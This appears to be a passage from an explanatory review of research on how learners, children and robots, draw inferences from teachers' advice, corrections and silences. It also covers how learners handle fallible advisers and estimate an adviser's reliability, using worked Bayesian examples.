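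Rubavičius also let a teacher correct the learner while it was acting. In a test with real fruit, the teacher asked a robot to put two Granny Smith apples in a basket. If the robot picked up the wrong apple, the teacher might say, "No. This is a golden delicious." The robot could learn what a Golden Delicious looks like, and also infer that the apple was not a Granny Smith, since otherwise the teacher would not have objected. A robot that asked questions and drew such inferences had an average total reward of 0.47 after four table layouts. A robot that asked questions but did not draw these inferences scored −3.45, and one that relied on corrections without asking questions scored −3.70.

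In these experiments the learner can tell that it is missing a concept when the instruction contains a new word. The 2019 learner gets no such hint from a remark about "just now". The block learner can ask only about words in the instruction, so it could not ask about a concept that the teacher left out.

### Letting the teacher see the misunderstanding

*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the teacher a way to find out what the learner believes. The learner is a program that builds toy trucks in a simulator and starts out knowing none of the parts or types of truck. If it can't find a part it needs, it asks a question such as "Is there a dumper?" If it makes a mistake, the teacher interrupts and asks what it was trying to do. It might reply that it meant to attach a particular kind of cabin.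 The teacher can then tell whether the program mistook one part for another or recognised the part correctly but doesn't know a rule about where it belongs.

In the second case, the teacher can state a general rule, such as "dump trucks have a dumper". The learner then knows which trucks the rule covers and avoids much of the guesswork behind the default reading.

Park and colleagues compared this approach with narrower forms of feedback on 30 sequences of 40 building tasks, and counted mistakes, including failures to find a part. One program learned only the names of parts. Another also remembered each correction in its narrowest form, such as not using a blue cabin of one type in a dump truck when a red cabin of another type was available. Remembering these corrections did not reliably reduce mistakes compared with knowing the names alone. The program that learned general rules made fewer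 mistakes than either, although it was no better at recognising parts.

The Edinburgh learner of 2019 risks applying a correction too widely, while the program that remembered single corrections applied them too narrowly to gain much. The teacher can help with both problems by stating the rule, but must know it and express it correctly. Park and colleagues' program treats what the teacher says as verified knowledge and rules out any plan that breaks a rule such as "all fenders of fire trucks are red". If the teacher got such a rule wrong, the program would reject valid designs. Rubavičius likewise assumes a teacher who knows the task perfectly and makes no accidental errors. The newer programs are better at deciding when to ask, but they still depend on the answers being true.

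## What a learner wrongly concludes from an adviser's silence

The wording of some advice shows that nothing has been left out, as "the two starry green cubes" did for the block learner, but most advice gives no such sign. A learner that treated the barley expert's answer about bad publicity as complete would conclude that fungus didn't matter, although the expert had said nothing false.

A learner that assumes its adviser would have mentioned anything else that mattered will treat whatever the adviser left out as absent, even when it isn't. The Edinburgh learners avoid this mistake by not assuming the advice is complete, but they also give up a great deal of information, because a helpful adviser's silence often does mean there is nothing more to say.

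### Reasoning backwards from a teacher's choice

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model what a learner can conclude from examples that someone has chosen to teach with. Suppose a person presses parts of an unfamiliar machine at random and one of them plays music. The person learns nothing about the parts they didn't press. But if someone who knows the machine demonstrates the music to explain how it works, a learner can conclude that the other parts probably do nothing, because a helpful teacher would have demonstrated them too if they did anything.

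The model consists of two formulas, in which h is a hypothesis, d is the set of examples and ∝ means "is proportional to":

P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α

P_learner(h|d) ∝ P_teacher(d|h) × P(h)

The first formula describes a teacher who knows that h is true and favours examples that will lead the learner to believe h. The number α controls how strongly the teacher favours them. At α = 0 the teacher picks any true example at random, and at very high values the teacher picks only the most convincing ones. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1. The second formula is Bayes' theorem. The learner weighs each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand, P(h), and by how likely a teacher would be to choose these examples if it were true.

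Each formula depends on the other's result, so Shafto and colleagues solve them in rounds. They start with a teacher who picks at random and calculate what a learner would believe. They then calculate what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat both calculations until the results stop changing.

Their simplest example is a line divided into three parts. A hidden segment covers one part or several neighbouring ones, and the teacher marks two parts as inside or outside it. If the segment covers all three parts, marking both ends as inside identifies it, since a segment containing both ends must contain the middle. Marking the middle and one end leaves two possible segments, so the learner gives the right one a probability of 0.5. The teacher therefore marks both ends with probability 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and each of the other pairs with probability 0.25. A teacher picking at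 random would choose each pair a third of the time.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a larger version of this game, in which the hidden shape was a rectangle on a board. Eighteen of the students first acted as teachers. After adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

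A learner would need six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, but one who trusts the teacher to choose well can make a good guess from two. If a careless teacher marks two points near the middle, a learner who draws the tightest rectangle around them will leave out most of the true rectangle, even though the teacher marked both correctly.

### How much doubt is enough

Suppose a device has between one and four functions, and the learner considers each number equally likely. A teacher demonstrates one function and stops. Let q be the probability that the teacher is complete, meaning they show every function. Otherwise, the teacher shows only one.

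If the device has one function, the learner is certain to see one. If it has two, three or four, the learner sees only one with probability 1 − q. The four equal starting probabilities cancel out, so

P(one function, given that the teacher showed one) = 1 / (1 + 3 × (1 − q))

| Probability that the teacher is complete (q) | Probability that the device has one function | Average number of functions still hidden |
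|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

A learner that is sure the teacher shows every function concludes that there is only one. At q = 0.7, the same demonstration leaves the learner very unsure whether there are more, and it should expect to find about one more function if it tries everything. Exploring is worthwhile unless the effort is nearly as great as the value of a function. At q = 0, the teacher always shows exactly one function, so its silence about others gives no information and the learner's probability that there are more doesn't change.

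Certainty based on silence is also hard to correct. A learner that misreads two remarks about umbrellas can notice that its conclusions contradict each other, but silence gives it no second statement to compare. A learner convinced that the device has only one function has no reason to press anything else, so it won't see evidence that it is wrong unless it presses another button at random or someone else does.

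The reason for an adviser's silence matters too. In the coffee task, the tolerant adviser said nothing about the umbrella because the robot was doing well enough, so a robot that took the silence to mean there was no umbrella would have been wrong.

### Preschoolers and a squeaking toy

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether young children reason this way. Eighty-five children aged four to six played individually at a science museum with a toy made of coloured pipes. The toy had four functions that were not obvious: pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors.

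The experimenter told the first group that she would show them how her toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. She did the same for the second group, then stopped because she had forgotten to write something down. For the third group, she pretended to have just found the toy, made it squeak apparently by accident, and repeated the action. The fourth group saw no function. She then encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked.

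| What the child saw | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The children who received the full lesson differed significantly from the other groups combined on every measure. Shorter play does not fully explain the result, because these children also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute. The most informative comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted. They heard the same explanation and saw the same squeaks, but had reason to think the teacher might have continued, and they found almost twice as many of the other functions.

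In a second experiment, 64 children saw the squeak in one of four ways. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard another child being taught found 0.75. Children who overheard their parent being taught found 1.31, and those who saw the experimenter make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment found 1.00.

The model of teaching can account for this pattern. A teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already believes, so a child can learn from what a teacher leaves out of a lesson for another child, who probably knows about as much. Omissions in a lesson for an adult are harder to interpret. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may instead have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, but point out that the children learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

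The effect begins before preschool. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues found that American two-year-olds explored a toy less after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accidental demonstration or none at all.

Bonawitz and colleagues consider the children's inference rational. The experimenter misled the children by withholding three functions, whereas a knowledgeable teacher with enough time would have shown all four and left little to discover. Assuming that a teacher has shown everything does more harm when the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored. In such cases, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners investigate first and teaching them afterwards.

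### When the learner notices the omission

*Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) reports later experiments on how children judge a teacher who leaves something out. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes the procedure. Children aged six and seven first explored a toy until they had found everything it did. Some had a toy with four working buttons, and others had one that looked nearly the same but had only one working button. They then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating only its wind-up mechanism, and rated the teacher's helpfulness on a 20-point scale.

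Both groups got the same lesson, but *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) reports that children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher 1.1 standard deviations lower, a large effect. In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. Six-year-olds explored this toy more widely if they had previously seen the teacher leave something out. In terms of the device example, they had lowered their estimate of q, so they inferred less from the teacher's silence about the new toy.

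The children could do this because they already knew everything about the first toy. A learner that depends entirely on its adviser cannot tell a complete lesson from an incomplete one, since both may contain the same demonstration. It needs a way to check, such as exploring part of the task alone before taking advice.

Children also seem to draw conclusions from silence before they recognise that a silence has misled someone. Gweon and Asaba showed children one teacher who demonstrated the only function of a toy and another who demonstrated one function out of four. Twenty-eight children aged six and seven rated the teacher who left functions out lower, whichever teacher they saw first. In two experiments, 82 children aged four and five did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher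 could have done instead. They compare this with earlier findings that young children accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping" when a dog is asleep too, but reject it if it begins with "only".

An omission is not always the teacher's fault. *Not by number alone* proposes a model for evaluating teachers by how carefully they chose their demonstrations given what they knew. If a teacher knows only one of a device's functions and demonstrates it, they have left nothing out by that standard, but the learner may still wrongly conclude that there are no others. The paper tested the model's predictions on adults in 15 variations of a lesson about a new device. The adults took into account how valuable the functions were as well as how many the teacher showed.

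Asking advisers to say everything would not be a good solution either. In another study that MIT News describes, Gweon and Schulz found that children prefer teachers who skip what the children already know or could work out. A good adviser therefore leaves things out on purpose, and the learner has to judge which omissions mean there is nothing more to know.

### Teaching or merely acting

Researchers have built similar reasoning into programs. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions, patterns that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. The examples people chose formed clusters that random examples would not, and the paper describes how to make an existing learning program use this structure. Such a program relies on the person trying to teach.

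Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. They call a person "literal" if the person pursues a goal while the robot watches, and "pedagogic" if the person acts to show the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot has to work out from someone's route whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. When the person takes the pavement, the pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed.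 The literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, still gives a 1/3 probability that the grass is allowed if it began with even odds.

Some invented payoffs show the cost of each mistake. A shortcut across the grass is worth 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is not, and the pavement scores 0. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal robot expects 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a point from the shortcut, so it takes it. The pedagogic robot stays on the pavement. If the grass is allowed half of the time, the average scores are:

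| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a teacher, but worst with someone who is just walking. Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never the cheaper error, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff. If U is that payoff, with the person listed first, then

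U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and, by assumption, does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that takes a pedagogic person literally therefore does at least as well as it would with a literal person, but a robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one may do worse than if it had taken that person literally.

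Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, across tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, which gave eight possible combinations, and the robots had to infer the right one from the person's route. In half of the experiment, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they also earned a bonus for what another person learned from watching them.

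As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only scoring points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

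Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring what a person wants. In their example, a person has one of two goals, which the robot considers equally likely. In nine observations, the person had the first goal three times and the second six times. One action occurred once under the first goal and twice under the second, which is a third of the observations for each. With a model that matches these frequencies, the two goals remain equally likely after the robot sees the action. A model that exaggerates how often the action occurs under the second goal predicts behaviour less well, but it leads the robot to infer the second goal, which is correct in two of the three cases where the action occurred.

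Milli and Dragan suggest putting more effort into making robots easier for people to teach, and less into making robots infer more from people's behaviour.

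## Telling a mistaken adviser from a missing variable

In the cases so far, the adviser told the truth and the learner inferred too much from a remark or a silence. Real advisers also say false things. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work and ran no experiments with one, but their rules are exact enough to work out how a false remark would affect their learner. The analysis below is based on their published procedure.

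### Following one wrong remark

Suppose the learner already knows about rain. As before, the umbrella scores 8 in rain and 4 on dry days, the sun hat scores 2 in rain and 7 on dry days, and it rains on 30 per cent of days. One wet morning the learner rightly takes the umbrella, but the adviser misremembers the weather and says the sun hat would have been better that morning.

The learner stores the partial description that the hat is better in some state that looks like this one. If the adviser were infallible, this description would stay true whatever the learner discovered later. Here it is false, because the umbrella is better on every wet morning. The procedure never deletes the description, so a learner that accepts only models consistent with all its advice, like that of Innes and colleagues, would have to reject the true model of the task.

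A learner that knew less would be safer. If it had no concept of rain, the partial description would mean only that the hat is better on some morning, which is true of dry ones. The more variables a learner knows, the fewer states each partial description covers, and the less likely a wrong remark is to be true of one of them by chance.

The default reading immediately lowers the learner's score, because the learner now wears the hat on every wet morning, regardless of its own data. It scores 2 on those mornings instead of 8, an average loss of 1.8 points a day. Through its occasional random actions, it will sometimes see that the umbrella scores 8 in rain, but the procedure doesn't let it use these results to overturn the advice.

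An adviser with a tolerance of 2 accepts a loss of 1.8 and says nothing more, so the mistake is permanent. An adviser with a tolerance of 1 speaks again and correctly says that the umbrella would have been better. The two remarks conflict, so the learner wrongly concludes that it is missing a variable and asks which variable differed between the two mornings.

If the mornings were identical, the question has no true answer. The procedure has no rule for this case, because it can't arise with an infallible adviser. A designer could let the adviser answer "none", and the learner would then know that one of the remarks was wrong, but not which.

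But most pairs of mornings differ in something. If the first was windy and the second calm, the adviser can truthfully answer "wind", even though wind is irrelevant to the choice. The learner then drops both default readings and treats windy and calm wet mornings as separate cases. If the adviser makes the same slip on a windy wet morning, the learner will wear the hat on all windy wet mornings. Correct remarks about calm ones will no longer conflict with this rule. A learner with a record of the wind on the first two mornings would adopt the rule straight away.

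If half of the wet mornings are windy, the rule loses 0.9 points a day, which the adviser with a tolerance of 1 accepts. An irrelevant variable only delays the learner when the adviser is infallible, but when the adviser is fallible, the variable can also prevent the remarks that would expose a mistake.

### What remains of the proofs

Lemma 2 assumes that when the learner does badly enough, the adviser names a better action. A mistaken adviser might instead keep recommending a worse action that the learner already knows, and never mention the one the learner needs. Lemma 3 also assumes that the adviser's remarks are true, and that the adviser correctly answers the question about what differed. Without these assumptions, neither lemma is guaranteed to hold, and neither is Theorem 1, which depends on them.

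Lemma 4 relies less on the adviser being right, because the learner detects unexplained rewards in its own records, and wrong remarks about actions don't affect this check. The adviser only has to answer truthfully when the learner asks which variable affects the reward. Lemma 1 does not involve the adviser. It shows that a learner that sometimes acts at random will eventually finish every episode, provided some policy always finishes them.

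A theorem's conclusion may still hold when its premises fail. In the example, the final loss was within the adviser's tolerance each time, as in the theorem. But if the adviser firmly believes that the hat is better in rain, it never objects to the hat on a wet morning, because it speaks only when another action seems better than the learner's. The learner then permanently loses 1.8 points a day, even if the adviser's tolerance is 0.1.

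### How often slips cause false conflicts

Suppose one action is always better in situations that look alike to the learner, and the adviser makes n remarks about the choice. Each remark is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The remarks agree only if all of them are right or all are wrong, so the probability of a false conflict is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ − eⁿ

| Error rate | 2 remarks | 10 remarks | 50 remarks |
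|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 65% | 99% |

An adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of contradicting themselves within ten remarks about the same choice. A task with 20 such choices and ten remarks about each would produce about eight false conflicts, and the published learner would treat every one as proof of a missing variable.

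### Weighing the two explanations

A learner can do better by looking at how often the adviser favours each option. Suppose that on ten mornings that look alike, the adviser favours the umbrella nine times and the hat once. One explanation is that the umbrella is always better and the adviser is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The probability of exactly nine remarks for the umbrella is then 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 0.315.

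The other explanation is that the adviser is always right and a hidden variable determines which action is better. If the learner considers every frequency of the hidden condition from 0 to 1 equally likely, then the 11 possible divisions of the ten remarks are equally likely too, and each has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091.

By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its prior odds for the two explanations by the ratio of these probabilities. If it began with even odds, it should now favour a slip by about 3.5 to 1 (0.315 to 0.091).

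| Remarks for umbrella and hat | Probability if the adviser slips | Probability with a hidden variable | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.315 | 0.091 | Slip, 3.5 to 1 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.075 | 0.091 | Hidden variable, 1.2 to 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.010 | 0.091 | Hidden variable, 9 to 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.00006 | 0.091 | Hidden variable, 1,500 to 1 |

These figures assume the learner already knows that, if one action is always better, it is the umbrella. If the hat is equally likely to be that action, the 9-to-1 split favours a slip by only 1.7 to 1, and the result for the even split does not change.

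The calculation also gives some support to asking at the first conflict. One remark for each action has a probability of 0.095 if the adviser slips and 1/3 if there is a hidden variable, so the evidence favours the hidden variable by 3.5 to 1. The learner should suspect a mistake when a single remark dissents after a long run of agreement.

It may be wrong to start with even odds. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label language data, cites an analysis of two sets of preference ratings. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Starting odds of 3 to 1 against error would make the 9-to-1 split almost a toss-up. These figures are only a rough guide for a single adviser, because the disagreements in those datasets are between different people and often concern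 matters of taste that no extra variable would settle.

The assumption about frequency matters more. If the learner knew that the hidden condition occurred on 5 per cent of mornings, an infallible adviser would favour the hat as often as one who is mistaken 5 per cent of the time, and counting remarks could not distinguish the two explanations. The same problem arises with the drug that harms carriers of a rare genetic trait. A program that dismissed the pharmacologist's one objection as a mistake would go on harming those patients.

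The mornings must also be a fair sample, so the table fits an adviser who comments on mornings picked at random. In Innes and Lascarides's protocol the sample is not fair, because the adviser speaks only after a bad choice. Once the learner takes the umbrella every day, the adviser can only correct it in favour of the hat.

### When the adviser repeats a mistake

Everything in the table depends on the adviser's errors being independent. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance that ten independent remarks are all wrong is about one in ten trillion. But if the adviser has a 5 per cent chance of holding a false belief about hats, there is also a 5 per cent chance that all ten remarks are wrong. The remarks would then agree with one another, so the learner would have no conflict to investigate.

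A mistake that depends on circumstances is even harder to recognise. Suppose the adviser watches from a window and can't see rain through fog, so it recommends the hat on every foggy wet morning. If half of the wet mornings are foggy, the remarks divide about evenly, and the odds in the table are 1,500 to 1 in favour of a hidden variable. Fog is indeed a hidden variable, but it determines when the adviser is wrong, not which action is better. When the learner asks what differed, the adviser can truthfully answer "fog". The learner then wears the hat on foggy wet mornings, and the adviser never contradicts this rule.

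More advice would not help, because the two explanations differ only in the rewards they predict. If the learner considers every frequency of fog equally likely, each division of the remarks again has a probability of 1/11, as it would if fog really did make the hat better. To tell the explanations apart, the learner has to take the umbrella on some foggy wet mornings, see that it scores 8, and treat that result as evidence against the advice.

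### A learner that expects the teacher to make mistakes

*Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) describes a learner that does not fully trust every correction. The learner has to stack ten coloured blocks into a tower that obeys certain rules. At first it knows neither the rules nor the words for colours, and it observes each block's colour only as numerical values. A simulated teacher corrects it with sentences such as "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks".

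This sentence could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The learner works out which meaning is more likely from the blocks it has just moved, and uses the same evidence to learn what "red" and "blue" look like. If it knows too little to decide, it can ask a question such as "is the top block red?"

A move can break a rule directly, as when the learner puts a red block on a yellow one although red blocks belong on blue. It can also break a rule indirectly. Putting a yellow block on a blue one is allowed in itself, but may leave too few blue blocks for the remaining red ones. A perfect teacher objects to both kinds of move immediately, so the learner can take silence to mean its last move was fine.

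The imperfect teacher can miss a direct or indirect violation, or object to one that the latest move did not commit. A teacher who notices an earlier mistake late might make the second error, and the learner would then blame the wrong move.

An earlier version of the learner treated "the teacher corrected this move" and "this move broke a rule" as the same fact. The new version separates them. It observes the correction and has to infer the violation, using the probability that the teacher misses a real violation and the probability that the teacher objects to a good move. Appelgren and Lascarides give 0.1 and 0.05 as examples. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its move broke a rule. If the teacher objects, the probability rises to

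0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

If the teacher stays silent, it falls to about 0.04. With a perfect teacher it would have gone to 1 or 0. This caution takes more computation because an imperfect teacher's feedback leaves many combinations of rules and colours possible, while a perfect teacher's rules out most of them. The new learner therefore tracks only the most probable combinations.

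Appelgren and Lascarides compared the new learner with the earlier one, which assumed a perfect teacher. When feedback was too contradictory for the earlier learner to draw any conclusion, that learner discarded the feedback on the current tower and started the next. Each learner had to build 50 towers under each of 50 sets of rules. Appelgren and Lascarides counted the moves that made a correct tower impossible without taking blocks off again.

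In the first experiment, the teacher overlooked between 10 and 100 per cent of indirect violations but made no other mistakes. Both learners made more bad moves than with a perfect teacher, but they performed as well as each other. By the end, they made new mistakes about as rarely as learners with a perfect teacher. Every correction they received was reliable, so the earlier learner lost little by trusting the corrections.

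In the second experiment, the teacher overlooked direct violations and objected to good moves, each with a probability of 10 or 25 per cent. Both learners did much worse than before, but the earlier one's performance dropped far more. On a significant number of rule sets, it never learned the task and ended up acting almost at random. The learner that allowed for mistakes mostly avoided such failures, and its results varied much less.

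Appelgren and Lascarides gave the new learner an advantage in the experiments by telling it the teacher's true error rates, which they suggest a learner could estimate from data. They did not test a teacher who believes in a wrong rule. The learner also never had to decide whether a contradiction came from a slip or from a colour it had never heard of, because the teacher's words introduced each new colour. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023), a later paper on teaching a program to do things gently or quickly, again assumes that feedback concerns the learner's latest action.

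### Human input that no hypothesis explains

A robot can also detect when a person's behaviour fits none of the goals it can represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot represents three features a person might care about: smooth motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Each of its hypotheses is a different weighting of these features, and it infers the weighting from how people move or push the arm.

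The robot models people as noisily optimal. It assumes that the probability of a movement is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the hypothesis and β sets how closely people are expected to follow that hypothesis. The noisily optimal teacher in the earlier umbrella example, who takes the umbrella on 98 per cent of rainy mornings, has a β of 1. At β = 0.1 the teacher would take it on only 60 per cent of them, and at β = 0 the teacher would choose at random.

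Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it along with the weights. If a hypothesis fits the person's movements well, its β is high. If β is low under every hypothesis, the robot can conclude that it doesn't understand what the person wants, then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

For a push during the task, the robot compares the person's effort with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows:

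β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight on effort in the model. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but with much more effort than lowering it required, so β is low. This suggests that the person was not trying to change the cup's height.

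Bobu and colleagues first had 12 people demonstrate movements to a robot. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis with high confidence. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, and when people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, its confidence was low under every hypothesis, as intended.

The method failed when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The opposite error occurred with a feature that the robot's model did include. People trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked clumsy, although all 12 together pointed to the right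 feature.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot while it worked. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target than treating every push as meaningful. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. A robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong lesson but still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

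Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The robot would estimate a low β if a person cared about something it couldn't represent, but also if the person pushed the arm clumsily or by mistake. A robot with many features has the opposite problem. It can nearly always find a hypothesis that fits a single push, so it needs varied examples to detect that no hypothesis fits them all.

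Later designs resolve the ambiguity by assuming one explanation. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot treats low confidence as a sign of a missing feature. It asks the person to guide its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above the laptop outwards, and learns the feature from these movements. An accidental push could therefore lead the robot to ask for demonstrations of a feature that does not exist.

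Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a robot that keeps adding features will eventually pick up false correlations. They add that a robot's confidence can also be low because it has the right feature but learned it badly. If a vase stood on the laptop during training, for example, the robot may not know which of the two to avoid once the laptop moves. Their method distinguishes a badly learned feature from a missing one, but it still assumes the fault lies in the robot's features and not in the person's push.

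### Questions and checks that can separate the explanations

A learner could ask the adviser to reconsider before asking what differed. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a similar idea to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement, by having people explain their labels and then judge whether the labels hold up. Suppose the adviser who favoured the umbrella nine times and the hat once reconsiders the odd remark, and this second judgement is also right 95 per cent of the time. The adviser is then 19 times as likely to stand by the remark if it was true as if it was a slip. If the adviser does stand by it, the odds move from 3.5 to 1 for a slip to about 5.5 to 1 for a hidden variable. However, people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, and an adviser with a false belief will confirm it every time.

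A more controlled comparison would reduce the risk of naming an irrelevant variable. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person corrects a robot by moving an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can account for the difference. If the adviser commented on two mornings that differed only in the wind, the comments would show whether wind affected the advice, but not whether the advice was right.

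The learner may also have had too few examples of a feature it already represents. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that detects which features people's demonstrations neglect, reports which ones it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned what people wanted significantly better this way than by asking at random.

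A program can check some claims without asking anyone. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that does household tasks in a text-based simulation while a simulated speaker makes true or false claims about where things are. The program can accept a claim, reject it, ask the speaker or go and look, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. In one case, the speaker says a saltshaker is in a cabinet. The program gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, so accepting or rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The program therefore opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

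With thorough checking, the program judged every claim correctly, but Cheng and colleagues note that this follows from the set-up, in which looking inside a container always reveals everything it holds. A learner can't tell from a single look whether an umbrella would have been better on a morning that is already over. It can only try the umbrella on similar mornings, and if it is missing a variable, it doesn't know which mornings are similar.

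## Estimating how reliable an adviser is

A learner can treat advice as evidence that may be wrong, and give more weight to advice from a more reliable adviser. Reliability, C, is the probability that a piece of advice is correct. An adviser with C = 1 is infallible, and one with C = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss when there are two options. Appelgren and Lascarides told their block-stacking learner how often its teacher made each kind of mistake. Outside a simulation, a learner usually has to estimate these rates, and it can't do so from the advice alone.

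### Turning labels into odds

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, a method for learning from people who aren't experts. A person labels the learner's actions "right" or "wrong", and Advise treats each label as evidence about which action is best. In the simplest case, there are two actions, one of which is best, and each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others.

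Suppose that on wet mornings a person has labelled the umbrella "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the umbrella is best, the person was correct r times and mistaken w times, which has probability C^r × (1−C)^w. If the hat is best, the person was mistaken r times and correct w times, which has probability (1−C)^r × C^w. For a learner that began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(umbrella is best) = C^r (1−C)^w / (C^r (1−C)^w + (1−C)^r C^w)

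Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1−C)^w leaves only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels, D = r − w:

P(umbrella is best) = C^D / (C^D + (1−C)^D)

With C = 0.8 and a surplus of 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Each surplus label multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 here, so three of them give odds of 64 to 1.

The learner can multiply these odds by the odds from its own experience. If its experience favours the hat by 10 to 1, the combined evidence favours the umbrella by 6.4 to 1, and a few more disappointing mornings with the umbrella could reverse this. Innes and Lascarides's learner can't let its own experience outweigh advice.

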